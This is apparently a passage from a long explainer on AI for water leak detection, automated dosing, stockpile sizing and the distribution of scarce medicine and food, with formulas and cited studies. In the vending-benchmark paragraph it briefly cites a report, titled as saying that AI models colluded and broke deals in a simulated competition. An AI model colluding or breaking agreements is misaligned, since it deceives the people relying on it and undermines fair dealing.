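
The Netherlands loses about 5 percent of its drinking water each year, and some other European countries lose more than 20 percent, according to *Sensor placement for real-life water distribution networks, ensuring observability under uncertainties* (2026). To find a leak, a utility has to detect that water is escaping, narrow down the location, and then dig to confirm it.

To detect leaks, software compares expected flow and pressure with sensor readings. This works best at about three in the morning, when few people use water and a steady flow into a district stands out. *iDMA*, by Barber, Ahearne and Nicol, describes how Sutton and East Surrey Water, in England, makes this comparison around the clock with signals from more than 1,000 sensors.

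More sensors also mean more false alarms. If each of $s$ sensors has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, the probability of at least one is:

$$P = 1-(1-p)^s$$

If 30 sensors each have a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 percent. In practice the errors are correlated, because a hot afternoon lowers the pressure at many sensors at once. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) therefore uses a test that accounts for these correlations, so that a utility can choose one false-alarm rate for the whole network.

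Sound helps to locate the leak. Escaping water makes a noise that travels along the pipe, and reaches the nearer of two sensors first. Software shifts one recording against the other until they match, a method called cross-correlation, and the size of the shift gives the delay. If the sensors are $L$ metres apart, the sound travels at $v$ metres a second and the delay is $\Delta t$ seconds, the distance from the nearer sensor to the leak is:

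$$x = \frac{L - v\,\Delta t}{2}$$

If two sensors are 200 metres apart and the sound of a leak travels along the pipe at 1,200 metres a second, reaching one sensor 0.05 seconds before the other, the leak is 70 metres from the nearer sensor. Real networks have branches and mixed pipe materials, which complicate the calculation. ASCE's *Enhanced way to pinpoint line leaks saves costs and water* (2025) describes a version of the method for such networks.

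In *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined when sensor data justify digging. They took the locations of 194 leaks that a Chinese utility repaired in 2025 and simulated the pressure changes its 23 sensors would have recorded. The median leak lost about 0.1 litres a second. At the sensor where it showed most clearly, it changed the pressure by the equivalent of about 2 millimetres of water, compared with typical sensor noise of 150 millimetres.

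Their program uses a model of the network to test rival explanations for the readings, including a surge in demand, a faulty sensor and a wrongly set valve. It recommends digging only if a leak fits the readings clearly better than the alternatives. Across 194 leaks, it recommended five digs, three of them in the right district. In 50 simulated cases without a leak, it recommended one dig. A program that had to name a location every time would have sent crews out for all 194 leaks and been right 12 percent of the time.

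More pressure sensors would not have helped much. Even with one at each of the network's 541 junctions, only five leaks would have stood out from the noise in a single reading. Measuring the flow into each of the 15 districts worked much better, because a leak adds its full volume to the inflow. These measurements identified the right district for 85 leaks, with no false alarms in 50 leak-free tests. A crew with listening equipment would still have to search the district for the leak. Mu and colleagues have not yet tested the program on live data.

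Utilities have tested sound and vibration sensors on real pipes. Affinity Water and the broadband company Openreach used fibre-optic cables to monitor 650 kilometres of pipe for three months. Vibrations from a leak slightly alter the light in the cables. The companies repaired more than 100 leaks and saved over 2 million litres a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fiber internet provider says it can detect leaking water pipes*. That is about 0.2 litres a second per leak. In the Chinese simulation, leaks generally had to lose 10 to 20 litres a second before pressure sensors could detect them.

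Northumbrian Water started a six-month trial of listening sensors in November 2025, and its *AI technology helps to hunt down leaks* reports a saving of nearly 6.4 million litres a day in early results. The company does not give the number of leaks, the number of false alarms or the baseline, without which it is unclear how many of the leaks its usual methods would have found anyway.

WaterWorld's *Missoula launches data-driven leak detection effort to curb decades of water loss* reports that Missoula, Montana, installed 30 sensors and found more than 12 unknown leaks, with no false alarms among the alerts checked in the field. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small and doesn't show how many leaks the sensors missed.

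### Utilities with few sensors or staff

Large utilities can afford permanent sensors and people to interpret the data. San Jose Water has listening sensors on fire hydrants. Software sorts the sounds, and a human analyst reviews them before anyone goes out to look, according to Trenchless Technology's *San Jose Water Tauts Leak Detection Program*.

A small utility can instead pay for a survey when it needs one. Hailey, Idaho, a city of about 9,900 people, surveyed 62 miles of pipe and found 22 hidden leaks, according to the vendor Oldcastle Infrastructure's *New leak detection technology saves Hailey 59M gallons of water annually* (2025). Roseville, California, found 12 leaks along more than 73 miles of pipe in 2025. The city's *Stopping sneaky leaks in their tracks* describes a survey guided by repair history, pipe materials and soil, and does not mention AI. Hailey found about twice as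 many leaks per mile, but it probably had more to find, because it had been losing an estimated 29 percent of its water. Roseville's staff also check whether each leak is on the city's side of the meter or the customer's, a distinction that matters here because disconnecting a household over a leak on its own side would be a decision over people.

A state can also buy the service for many small utilities at once. New Mexico hired the company ASTERRA to search for leaks in satellite data, and inspectors then checked the locations on the ground. The first phase, which ended in May 2025, found 82 leaks across five communities and saved an estimated 240 gallons a minute, or about 1.3 million litres a day, according to WaterWorld's *New Mexico expands satellite leak detection program with ASTERRA*.

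Dosing is harder to buy as an occasional service because the water changes every day. Drayton Valley, a small town in Alberta, Canada, uses an agent that automatically adjusts the coagulant dose within limits that operators manage. RL Core, the vendor, reports in *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* that chemical costs are 13 percent lower and that the plant now responds to changes in about one hour instead of 12. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* adds that the plant wastes 15 percent less water when it cleans its filters. Neither account says how long the comparison lasted or how often operators had to correct the agent.

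Research at a pilot plant in the same town shows how hard it is to test such an agent in advance. The plant has no simulator, so Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tried to build a substitute from its sensor records. Two neural networks stopped producing realistic readings after about 50 to 100 steps, or a few minutes at most. A method that looks up similar moments in the records did much better for the pressure at the filters, but less well for other sensors. The program in these tests only predicted readings and never changed a dose, so the study does not show whether automatic dosing is safe.

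Small towns have a stronger reason than cities to let software act by itself. They cannot always count on having skilled operators, according to CIFAR's *Artificial intelligence (AI) provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water* (2021). A recommendation made overnight is useless if nobody is there to read it. One compromise is to let the software adjust the dose within a narrow range and call an operator about any larger change. The town would still need someone who can answer the call and run the works by hand.

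## Deciding how much medicine and food to hold in reserve

A water tank holds a reserve for a few hours, but a medicine warehouse may hold one for months and a grain store for years. Health ministries and food agencies still face much the same choice as a water utility that sets a minimum level for its tank. People go without if the reserve is too small, but if it is too large, the agencies waste money on stock that expires or rots.

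### The value of a shortage

Operations researchers call the simplest version of this choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who buys newspapers each morning without knowing how many customers will come. Let $C_u$ be the cost of being one unit short and $C_o$ the cost of one unit left unused. The best stock $q^*$ is then enough to meet demand $D$ with this probability, a rule that Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, use to test language models:

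$$P(D \le q^*) = \frac{C_u}{C_u + C_o}$$

Adding one more unit to the stock saves $C_u$ if demand exceeds the stock and wastes $C_o$ if it does not. Adding units is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected waste, which happens at the probability in the formula.

Suppose a group of clinics uses an average of 100 packs of an antibiotic a month, and demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20. If being one pack short is nine times as bad as having one left over, the stock should cover demand with probability 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. In a normal distribution, 90 percent of outcomes fall below the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, so the clinics should hold 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126 packs.

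The answer changes with the value placed on a shortage:

| Cost of a missing pack (an unused one costs 1) | Chance that the stock is enough | Packs to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 4 | 80% | 117 |
| 9 | 90% | 126 |
| 99 | 99% | 147 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 162 |

A shop can use its lost profit as the cost of a shortage, but when an antibiotic is missing, a patient may die. No sales record contains a price for that, so people have to set the value. Software can run the formula backwards to show them what value a given stock level implies. A ministry that holds 117 packs is acting as if a missing pack were only four times as bad as a wasted one, and officials who think that ratio is too low should hold more.

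AI helps with the other input, the forecast. If a better model halves the standard deviation to 10, the clinics need only 113 packs for the same 90 percent protection. People still decide how much protection to provide.

### Delivery times, expiry and storage sites

If the clinics order every month and each order takes three months to arrive, today's order has to keep them supplied until next month's order arrives, four months from now. Average demand over four months is 400 packs. If demand is independent from month to month, the standard deviation over four months is 40, twice the monthly figure, because it grows with the square root of time. The target stock is then 451 packs, including those already on order.

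Late deliveries matter more than most forecasting errors. If $T$ is the average number of months to cover, $s_T$ its standard deviation, and $m$ and $s$ the mean and standard deviation of monthly demand, the total uncertainty is:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{T s^2 + m^2 s_T^2}$$

If delivery times have a standard deviation of one month, the target rises from 451 packs to 538. Halving the uncertainty in monthly demand would lower it only to 531, while halving the variation in delivery times would lower it to 482. A ministry with unreliable deliveries should probably make them more reliable before it buys a better forecasting model. Bastani, Bastani and Chung (2024) point out in *Optimizing Health Supply Chains in LMICs with Machine Learning* that health facilities in poorer countries may receive new stock only every few months. These facilities therefore have to forecast a long way ahead.

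Medicines also expire. The usual remedy is rotation, in which the oldest stock goes into ordinary use and new stock replaces it. Suppose hospitals use 6,000 packs a year of a drug that keeps for three years. With a reserve of 12,000, each pack leaves after two years with a year of shelf life left. A reserve of 24,000 is too large for the hospitals to use up in time, so about 2,000 packs a year would expire.

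Rotation makes an unused pack cheaper, which justifies a larger reserve. If the clinics could not rotate their antibiotic and each unused pack cost 3 instead of 1, the formula would give a stock of 113 packs instead of 126. Rotation doesn't work for products with almost no ordinary use, such as smallpox vaccine, because hospitals cannot use up the supply. The US health department committed nearly 5 billion dollars to medical stockpile purchases from 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 funds, mostly for anthrax and smallpox, according to HSToday's *GAO*.

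Storing everything in one place requires less stock. Four regions that each hold 126 packs for a month need about 503 in total, but a shared store needs only 451, because high demand in one region often coincides with low demand in another. That saving disappears in an epidemic that hits every region at once. A flood or blocked road can also cut off the whole reserve more easily when it is in one place, which is a risk for Sierra Leone, where all nine central medicine warehouses are in the capital.

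A cyberattack can also spoil refrigerated stock. In November 2026, staff at a supermarket in Sjöbo, Sweden, threw away frozen food after hackers raised the freezer temperature to 50 degrees Celsius, according to a photo caption in *For Europe, food security becomes national security* (Tellyn, 2026). Spreading stock across several cold stores offers little extra protection if one attack can reach all their controls.

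### Pandemics, wars and failed harvests

Late shipments and winter flu happen often enough for a model to learn from them. Pandemics, wars and simultaneous harvest failures in several countries are rare, and each differs from the last. Under the bell curve in the antibiotic example, demand would reach 200 packs in one month about once every 290,000 years, but a real epidemic could double demand in weeks. A machine-learning model trained only on ordinary years would also underestimate this risk, however accurate its monthly forecasts.

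Planners can use stress tests for such events without estimating how probable they are. They describe a scenario, calculate how much people would need and how much would arrive, and work out when the stock would run out. Then they repeat the calculation with a bigger reserve or a second supplier.

In the 2024 drought, for example, Zimbabwe's government gave 328,000 tonnes of grain to about 6.5 million people and supplied 33,000 tonnes for school meals, according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Rebuilds Grain Reserves As El Niño Drought Threat Looms*. The state grain board held about 239,000 tonnes in late July 2026. The government wants 450,000 tonnes by the end of the year because forecasters expect El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to southern Africa. The scenarios below are illustrative and assume no imports or new harvest.

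| Scenario | Tonnes needed | With 239,000 tonnes | With 450,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeat of 2024 | 361,000 | 122,000 short | 89,000 left |
| A repeat of 2024, with a fifth of the stock spoiled | 361,000 | 170,000 short | 1,000 short |
| Two such years in a row | 722,000 | 483,000 short | 272,000 short |

The target covers one drought like the one in 2024 if most of the grain stays edible. For a second year, the government would need a much larger reserve or imports arranged in advance.

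AI can help planners test reserves against more scenarios. A program can run thousands of combinations of drought, spoilage and closed ports and list those that would empty the stores, and a language model can suggest scenarios that planners have overlooked. People still have to choose which scenarios are worth paying to prepare for, and they need to know the risks. According to HSToday, the US Government Accountability Office found that the health department's planning reports for the national stockpile did not communicate those risks.

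The European Union also starts from threats. An annex to the European Commission's *Preparing the EU for the next health crisis* (2025) ranks health threats to guide research, purchasing and stockpiling. The wider EU strategy does not try to store vast quantities of everything, according to *Questions and answers on the EU Stockpiling Strategy*, a Commission text on the website 1848. One alternative is to pay factories to stay ready to produce, since unused capacity does not expire.

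A reserve that passes one country's stress test can still harm other countries. Finland has stored grain since 1726, and Norway, Sweden, India and Indonesia are now building up food stocks, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world has started stockpiling food again* (2026). Many economists warn that if countries hoard at the same time, prices rise and the poorest importers suffer most. An optimiser that counts only domestic shortages will ignore that harm.

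### What public stockpiles use AI for

Public food agencies mostly use AI to look after and move stock, rather than to decide how much to hold. India's system, which serves nearly 800 million people a month, is introducing image analysis to check rice for broken grains and impurities, cameras that count bags, and sensors in stores, according to The Tribune's *How smart systems are modernising food distribution*. The only measured benefit is in transport, where Indian states report saving about 2.38 billion rupees a year with software that plans truck routes.

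States have also deleted 21.8 million ration cards after database checks, and the government plans to add machine learning to these checks. Unlike counting bags, deleting a household's card is a decision over people rather than goods.

The UN's World Food Programme has installed a monitoring system at 12 sites in India, with 33 to 40 sensors for a 1,500-tonne warehouse, according to ETV Bharat's *AI इम्पैक्ट समिट* (2026). The system tracks conditions such as temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide, and alerts staff to possible spoilage. Government stores have traditionally relied on periodic hand sampling, so the system could plausibly warn staff earlier, but ETV Bharat gives no figure for grain saved. Zimbabwe's government says its planned "artificial intelligence-powered silos" will preserve grain for up to five years, but it gives no results either.

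There is even less evidence from medical stockpiles. ASPR's *Inventory Overview* describes how the US Strategic National Stockpile manages medicines, from purchase to transport, without mentioning AI. In May 2026 the US Department of Veterans Affairs posted a contract notice, *AI-Powered Demand Planning & Analytics* (2026), for models that forecast demand and plan inventory. Another federal notice, *AI and Advanced Analytics for VMI Optimization*, covers similar tools for protective equipment. These notices describe what agencies want to buy, so they aren't evidence that the tools work.

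The EESC's *EU Medical Countermeasures and Stockpiling Strategies* (2026) cites persistent shortages of critical medicines as a reason for more coordination in Europe. EUbusiness' *EU stockpiling strategy strengthens crisis readiness* lists EU measures including joint purchasing and monitoring of wastewater for disease. The wastewater data could feed a forecasting model, but the article doesn't list one among the measures.

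Early warning may be AI's most useful contribution, because a few months' notice lets a government buy grain before a shortage. Swanson, Curtis and colleagues add in *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (2026) that AI can trigger preapproved action instantly. An automatic grain purchase would go beyond advice, even if officials had set its conditions. Buying food usually takes weeks, so having a person approve the order would add little delay.

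### Language models as stock managers

A language model can read a supplier's email or a news report, which an ordinary inventory formula cannot. Researchers have used simulations to test whether language models can also decide how much to order.

Early language models often ordered close to average demand, whatever a shortage cost. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested three of them on a product whose demand was spread evenly between 1 and 300 units. When shortages were expensive, the best order was 225, but GPT-4 ordered 182 on average and the small LLaMA-8B ordered 148. When shortages were cheap, the best order was 75, but GPT-4 ordered 175. People in an earlier experiment made similar mistakes. The bias persisted even when the researchers gave the models the formula for the best order. In a medicine reserve, this bias would leave too little stock of the items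 that patients can least do without.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pull towards the average in most of the five models they tested. In a simulated supply chain, every model's orders also varied more than demand, a problem called the bullwhip effect. Sharing information between the stages of the chain reduced it. The models handled uncertain timing less well than uncertain quantities, which is a serious weakness for reserves with unreliable deliveries.

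Newer models still struggle to run a shop alone. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated supermarket with 96 products, ageing stock and delayed deliveries. Even in each model's best run, only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lasted the full 180 days. GPT-5.5 let 1.1 percent of its goods expire, against 0.6 percent under a hand-written policy, and ended with less than a fifth of that policy's wealth. The comparison favours the policy, which could see data hidden from the models. At least one product ran short on 137 days under GPT-5.5 and on 122 days under the policy, so these shortages are weak evidence about the model's ability. More worryingly, some models placed orders without checking demand or existing stock.

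In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Andon Labs, which developed the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about 63,000 dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a best average balance of 11,182 dollars, for Claude Opus 5. The models in that test ran competing machines, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

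Combining an AI model with an inventory formula works better than using either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,320 simulated cases and scored each method by its share of the profit possible with no missed sales or leftover stock. The formula alone scored 0.445, and Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494. When the model could see the formula's recommendation and override it, the score rose to 0.538. The model helped most when deliveries were unpredictable and some orders never arrived, because it could infer that a shipment was lost. The formula did better when demand was steady, because the model mistook random variation for trends.

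The same study found that when the model chose the orders on its own, it barely responded to the value people placed on avoiding a shortage. As that value rose, the formula's recommended target went from having enough stock 50 percent of the time to 95 percent, but the model had stock left over in 74 percent of periods at the lowest target and 76 percent at the highest. Officials could raise the value of avoiding a medicine shortage and see almost no change in the orders. The response was nearly four times as large when the model supplied only the forecast and the formula calculated the order. That arrangement suits a public reserve better, provided that someone watches for lost shipments.

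Baek and colleagues also tested 69 people in a classroom game. Participants who saw the model's advice and made the final decision scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the same system without a person. Those who only gave the model occasional guidance scored 0.464. This supports having the model advise and a person decide, though the game rewarded profit on clothing sales, the models were small, and participants did not have to manage hundreds of medicines on a busy day.

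Human input can also make forecasts worse. The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies the armed forces, found that information from its customers improved only 25 percent of its statistical forecasts. Baek and colleagues cite an older study of four companies in which small manual adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and large ones to improve it. Planners may therefore do best to accept forecasts that differ slightly from their own estimates, and change them when they have information the program lacks, such as news that a ship has sunk.

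## Distributing scarce medicine and food

After a health ministry decides how much medicine to hold, it has to divide it among its clinics. Even when a country has enough of a drug in total, some clinics can run out and turn patients away while the surplus at others expires.

### Dividing a fixed stock

Suppose a ministry has 100 packs of a drug for two clinics, and each patient needs one pack. Clinic A needs 50. Clinic B needs 30 in a normal month and 90 in an outbreak, and a normal month and an outbreak are equally likely. The table shows the average number of patients who would go without the drug under four plans.

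| Packs to A | Packs to B | Expected shortage at A | Expected shortage at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 45.5 | 54.5 | 4.5 | 17.75 | 22.25 |
| 10 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The third plan divides the packs in proportion to average demand, which is 50 at A and 60 at B. This leaves about 22 patients without medicine, although it seems fair. Sending 50 packs to each clinic leaves 20, because patients will certainly use the first 50 packs at A and the first 30 at B. A 51st pack at A would go to waste, but each further pack at B has a 50 percent chance of reaching a patient, so the last 20 packs should go to B.

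For hundreds of clinics, an optimiser solves the same problem:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_N}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max(D_n-s_n-a_n,\,0)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n\le b,\quad a_n\ge 0$$

$D_n$ is the uncertain demand at clinic $n$, $s_n$ is the stock it already has, $a_n$ is the amount to send and $b$ is the total available. The $\max$ sets surpluses to zero so that only shortages count, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forecast distribution of demand. In practice, the program draws many possible sets of demands from the forecast and finds the plan with the smallest average shortage across them.

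The formula adds up the shortages regardless of which clinics have them. In the example, A gets everything it needs and B gets 10 packs fewer than its average demand. If the ministry had 120 packs, B would get 10 more than its average. Clinics with unpredictable demand therefore tend to get less than they need when stock is scarce, and a clinic's demand may look unpredictable only because its staff are too busy to keep good records. The plan therefore affects who goes short, and it may even count as a decision over people.

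### Sierra Leone's free medicines

Sierra Leone has tested this approach nationwide. Since 2010 the government has offered free care and medicine to pregnant women and children under five, but 717 mothers still die for every 100,000 live births, one of the highest rates in the world. International donors provide most of the medicines, in amounts that vary widely, and the National Medical Supplies Agency distributes them once a quarter. A clinic that receives too little may have to wait three months for more. Analytics at Wharton reports that before the project, 40 percent of patients left without the medicines they needed.

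The evidence comes from *Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (Chung, Abdulai and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). An earlier draft, *Improving Access to Essential Medicines in Sierra Leone via Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues), describes the methods in detail.

The agency used to rely on a complex spreadsheet. It typically set aside 70 percent of each product for the districts' medical stores and the rest for hospitals. Each district's share depended on its population, poverty and requests, and the district then divided it among its clinics. The requests were based on what clinics had handed out in the previous three months, so a clinic that had run out could appear to need less than it did. District managers distrusted the results and changed many of them by hand. In one district in early 2022, 10 percent of the clinics that had previously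 run out were still short, while 22 percent of those with stock had more than they needed.

The new system forecasts demand for each product at each clinic, and the optimiser divides the national stock directly among the clinics, skipping the district step. The system then lists the batches for warehouse staff to pack. District managers can override the plan.

### Forecasting from poor records

The researchers had an average of only 28 reliable records for each product at each clinic, too few to train a separate model for every pair. They pooled the data, an approach called multi-task learning, and trained one model for all the medicines and another for supplies such as gloves. If demand for a drug rises in the rainy season at clinics with good records, the model can predict a similar rise at a clinic with too few records to show it. Each model is a random forest, which averages the predictions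 of many decision trees. In one test, this approach was more accurate than a three-month average for all eight products.

Pooling does not fix misleading records. When a clinic runs out of a medicine, its records show how much it handed out, which is less than patients wanted. The researchers left those months out of the training data, but this removes the most information about the clinics that run out most often. Poor and understaffed clinics are also the most likely to submit incomplete records.

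To correct for this, the researchers made a second estimate of demand, using clinic records only to set the average demand per person. They combined satellite images, population maps and travel times to estimate how many people each clinic serves, and used the census to estimate how many of those are women and young children. For example, if a clinic serves 4,000 people, 30 percent of them are eligible, and each eligible person uses an average of 0.05 packs a quarter, the clinic should need about 60 packs a quarter. The researchers added these estimates to the training data as artificial records. The fewer real records there are, the more the artificial ones pull the forecast towards the population estimate.

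The third technique, decision-aware learning, focuses on the forecasts that matter most to the allocation. An error of 20 packs makes no difference to a clinic with 200 to spare, but it can leave 20 patients without medicine at a clinic about to run out. The researchers first trained an ordinary model and used it to plan past deliveries. They then trained a new model, giving extra weight to the cases where the first plan would have left a clinic short.

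Before using the system, the team tested it on historical data held out of training, with supplies set low. It left 98 percent less unmet demand than the old spreadsheet and 88 percent less than forecasts based on a three-month average. However, it left only 27 percent less than a plan that divided stock by population, and 5 percent less than the same system without the extra weighting. This suggests that a ministry could get much of the benefit by replacing a bad spreadsheet with simple population shares.

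### The trial in five districts

In 2023 the government used the system in five of the country's 16 districts, which it chose through a randomised schedule. It had already fixed the amounts for the other 11 districts, so the system could not take medicine from them. The comparison covered 1,058 clinics and other health facilities, 312 of them in the five districts that used the system.

Because supplies change every quarter, the researchers used synthetic difference-in-differences rather than a simple before-and-after comparison of consumption. This method weights the untreated facilities so that their earlier trend matches that of the treated ones, then compares how consumption changed in the two groups afterward. For instance, if consumption rose from 100 packs to 107 at treated clinics but fell from 100 to 90 in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 17 packs, or 19 percent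 of 90.

The actual estimate was also 19 percent in both the draft and the published study. The draft reported a 44 percent rise at facilities that had run out before, but the published figure is 32 percent, according to Penn Today's *Transforming Health Care Logistics With Low-Cost AI*. The estimated number of women and children the national system covers also fell, from 3.7 million in the draft to about 2 million in *Data from* (2026), the study's public data release.

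Staff mostly followed the recommendations. Adherence, calculated in the draft by comparing deliveries with the plan, ranged from 89 to 100 percent across districts. Consumption rose by 36 percent in the three districts with the highest adherence. After the government extended the system nationwide later in 2023, every district reported full adherence, which may reflect automation bias as well as good advice.

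The system, which the government now owns, costs $30 a month to run and needs no extra staff. Chung told Penn Today that local officials had worried that a foreign AI tool might replace them or leave them responsible if something went wrong. She spent weeks training them and designed the software to resemble their existing spreadsheets.

### How reliable is the 19 percent?

The direction of the result is well supported. Trends did not differ significantly before the trial, and consumption rose only after the system started. A comparison with 25 products that the system did not allocate also showed a rise. The draft gives that rise as 48 percent in one place and 40 percent in another, so the size of the effect is much less certain.

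One problem is that the government assigned the system to whole districts, and only five of the 16 received it. The analysis includes 1,058 facilities, but clinics in the same district share managers, roads and vehicles, so a single event can affect them all. One unusually well-run district among the five could have a large effect on the average.

The trial also covered only one round of deliveries, which reached clinics by the end of July, after the presidential election had delayed three of the five districts. The whole country had the system by the next round, which left no untreated districts for comparison, and the agency had too little stock to carry out the round after that. The study therefore can't show whether the gain lasted, or how much of it came from the forecasts rather than the training sessions or the decision to bypass the districts.

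The study measured consumption because nobody records the patients a clinic turns away. If the number of patients who need a drug is fixed, each extra pack handed out means one fewer patient without it. But staff with fuller shelves might give each patient more, and some medicine might be taken from the clinic and sold privately. Analytics at Wharton notes that supply chain problems may help the illegal trade in medicines. The study did not measure illness or deaths.

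Missing records are another possible source of error. Before the trial, nearly four-fifths of the data for iron tablets were missing in both groups. Afterwards, 84 percent were missing in the comparison districts but only 53 percent in the treated ones. The researchers tried three ways of filling such gaps, and the rise remained significant each time.

The 19 percent also does not necessarily mean 19 percent more packs. To combine products as different as tablets and gloves, the draft measures how far each facility's consumption is above or below the average for that product, in standard deviations. It then calculates the percentage on that scale, weighting every product equally, so plastic envelopes count as much as misoprostol, a drug for severe bleeding after childbirth. In a simpler version of the comparison, the rise was 0.124 standard deviations. For zinc tablets, that would be roughly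 98 more a month at a facility that uses the average of 527, or about 19 percent. The 19 percent figure is therefore plausible for common medicines, but it may be quite wrong for others.

### Why fewer stockouts can leave more patients without medicine

Stockouts, in which a facility runs out of a product, did not fall significantly in the trial. The number of stockouts is a poor objective, however, so this result is not necessarily a failure.

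Suppose a hospital needs 1,000 packs of a drug, eight small clinics need about 50 each, and the agency has 1,200. A program that minimises unmet demand would send about 400 packs to the clinics and 800 to the hospital, leaving roughly 200 patients without the drug. The hospital would run out, which would count as one stockout.

If the program minimised the number of stockouts instead, sending the 800 packs to the hospital would not improve its score, because the hospital would run out anyway. It would score better by sending them to the clinics as extra protection against a busy month. The hospital would still be the only place to run out, but 1,000 of its patients would go without while hundreds of packs sat unused in the clinics. A ministry that judged its managers by the number of stockouts could encourage the same mistake without any software.

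There are few large facilities, but a shortage at one also affects patients from the surrounding villages. *Behind the Paper*, a researcher's account of the project, describes how the team first considered giving rural clinics priority. On field visits, they found that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, so patients travelled to larger ones in an emergency.

A program that counts only unmet demand treats a village clinic with no medicine as no worse off than a hospital that is short by the same number of packs. The difference matters a great deal to a family that has walked for hours to the clinic. A ministry could guarantee each open clinic a small minimum supply and let the optimiser divide the rest.

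Even a good plan depends on delivery. During the rainy season in 2025, teams used off-road vehicles, motorbikes, canoes and ferries to reach 189 health units in two districts within five days, according to Concern Worldwide's *Last-mile Health Supply Chains in Sierra Leone*. In two other districts, teams faced late fuel, storm damage and internet failures that affected the supply system. Chiefs, youth leaders and other residents help check that the goods arrive, which gives the agency evidence that its computer records cannot provide.

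### Choosing foods, suppliers and routes

The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) also has to decide what to send. Different foods can meet the same nutritional needs, and the one that is cheapest to buy may be expensive to deliver. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for these choices. The model plans the mix of foods, suppliers, routes and form of aid (food, cash or vouchers) together, according to F&BKP's *Food for All Talk* (2019). People who receive cash or vouchers can buy food that WFP does not have to transport.

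In an invented example, an operation needs 3,000 tonnes of beans or lentils over three months, and its current stock will last four weeks.

| Option | Price per tonne | Transport per tonne | Total | Arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans from overseas | $600 | $250 | $850 | 4 months |
| Lentils from a neighbouring country | $680 | $90 | $770 | 6 weeks |
| Local lentils | $800 | $20 | $820 | 2 weeks |

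The beans have the lowest purchase price but the highest total cost, and they arrive too late. The neighbouring country's lentils are cheapest overall, but they would leave people without food for two weeks. The best plan is to buy 500 tonnes locally to cover those two weeks and the other 2,500 tonnes from the neighbour. This costs 2.335 million dollars, 125,000 less than buying everything locally.

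WFP also aims to support local farmers and markets, so its procurement policy lets offices pay up to 20 percent more for local food than for imported food. The local lentils cost about 6 percent more than the neighbour's, so officials could reasonably buy all 3,000 tonnes locally. An optimiser that minimises cost will not select this option unless someone adds the policy to its objective or constraints.

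Delivery routes are hard to plan because a driver can visit just ten schools in more than 3.6 million orders. Suppose two schools are each 40 kilometres from a warehouse and 5 kilometres apart. Two separate return trips cover 160 kilometres, but a single trip to both covers 85. That works only if one truck can carry both loads and use the roads to both schools, so the program needs accurate information about the trucks and roads.

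### What the tools have saved

WFP has built several tools for this work. Optimus plans food baskets, suppliers and delivery networks. SCOUT plans where and when to buy food for a whole region and where to store it. PRISMA tracks stocks and suggests how to move them within a country. Route the Meals plans warehouses and truck routes.

Peters and colleagues report that their model cut the cost of the World Food Programme's (WFP) operation in Iraq by 12 percent without reducing the nutritional value of the food. It also helped planners expand the operation in Yemen from three million to six million people. In Devex's *How the World Food Programme is using AI*, a WFP official says Optimus has saved $50 million and that 20 countries have used it.

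SCOUT saved 2 million dollars in 2024 by replanning the supply of one commodity in West Africa, and another 4.2 million in 2025, according to WFP. The agency expects wider use of the tool to save more than 25 million a year, which is about a quarter of one percent of the 9.8 billion dollars it had in 2024. SCOUT may be more valuable for its speed, since it has cut emergency planning from two weeks to one day. WFP credits that speed with preventing a month-long interruption of nutrition programmes for 270,000 people in 2023.

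WFP reports that with PRISMA, food losses in Nigeria fell from 159 tonnes to none within 15 months. In Pakistan, better planning avoided 57,000 dollars in transport costs and saved 448 staff hours. WFP values those hours at 88,000 dollars, or almost 200 dollars an hour, which looks high.

The first three pilots of Route the Meals saved 373,000 dollars, or about 15 cents for each of the 2.5 million people they reached. In Haiti, new warehouse locations and routes cut the distance trucks travelled to deliver school meals by 24 percent. In El Salvador, WFP expected recommendations to the government to cut delivery costs by 36 percent, but this is not a measured result.

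All these savings are WFP's own estimates, and they depend on what WFP assumes it would have spent without the tools. An independent evaluation that WFP (2025) commissioned found positive results in some pilots but no comprehensive evidence yet that the newer tools save money. It also found that the number of tools can hinder their use, and that offices have little guidance on how to balance cost, speed, quality and risk. Some offices have made their own spreadsheets instead.

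The evaluation also examined the cost of transporting and distributing each tonne of food. Efficiency improved between 2019 and 2022, but from 2023 more frequent large emergencies reversed the gains. The main influences on cost were conflict and the strength of a country's institutions, which routing software can't change.

### Moving food and selecting recipients

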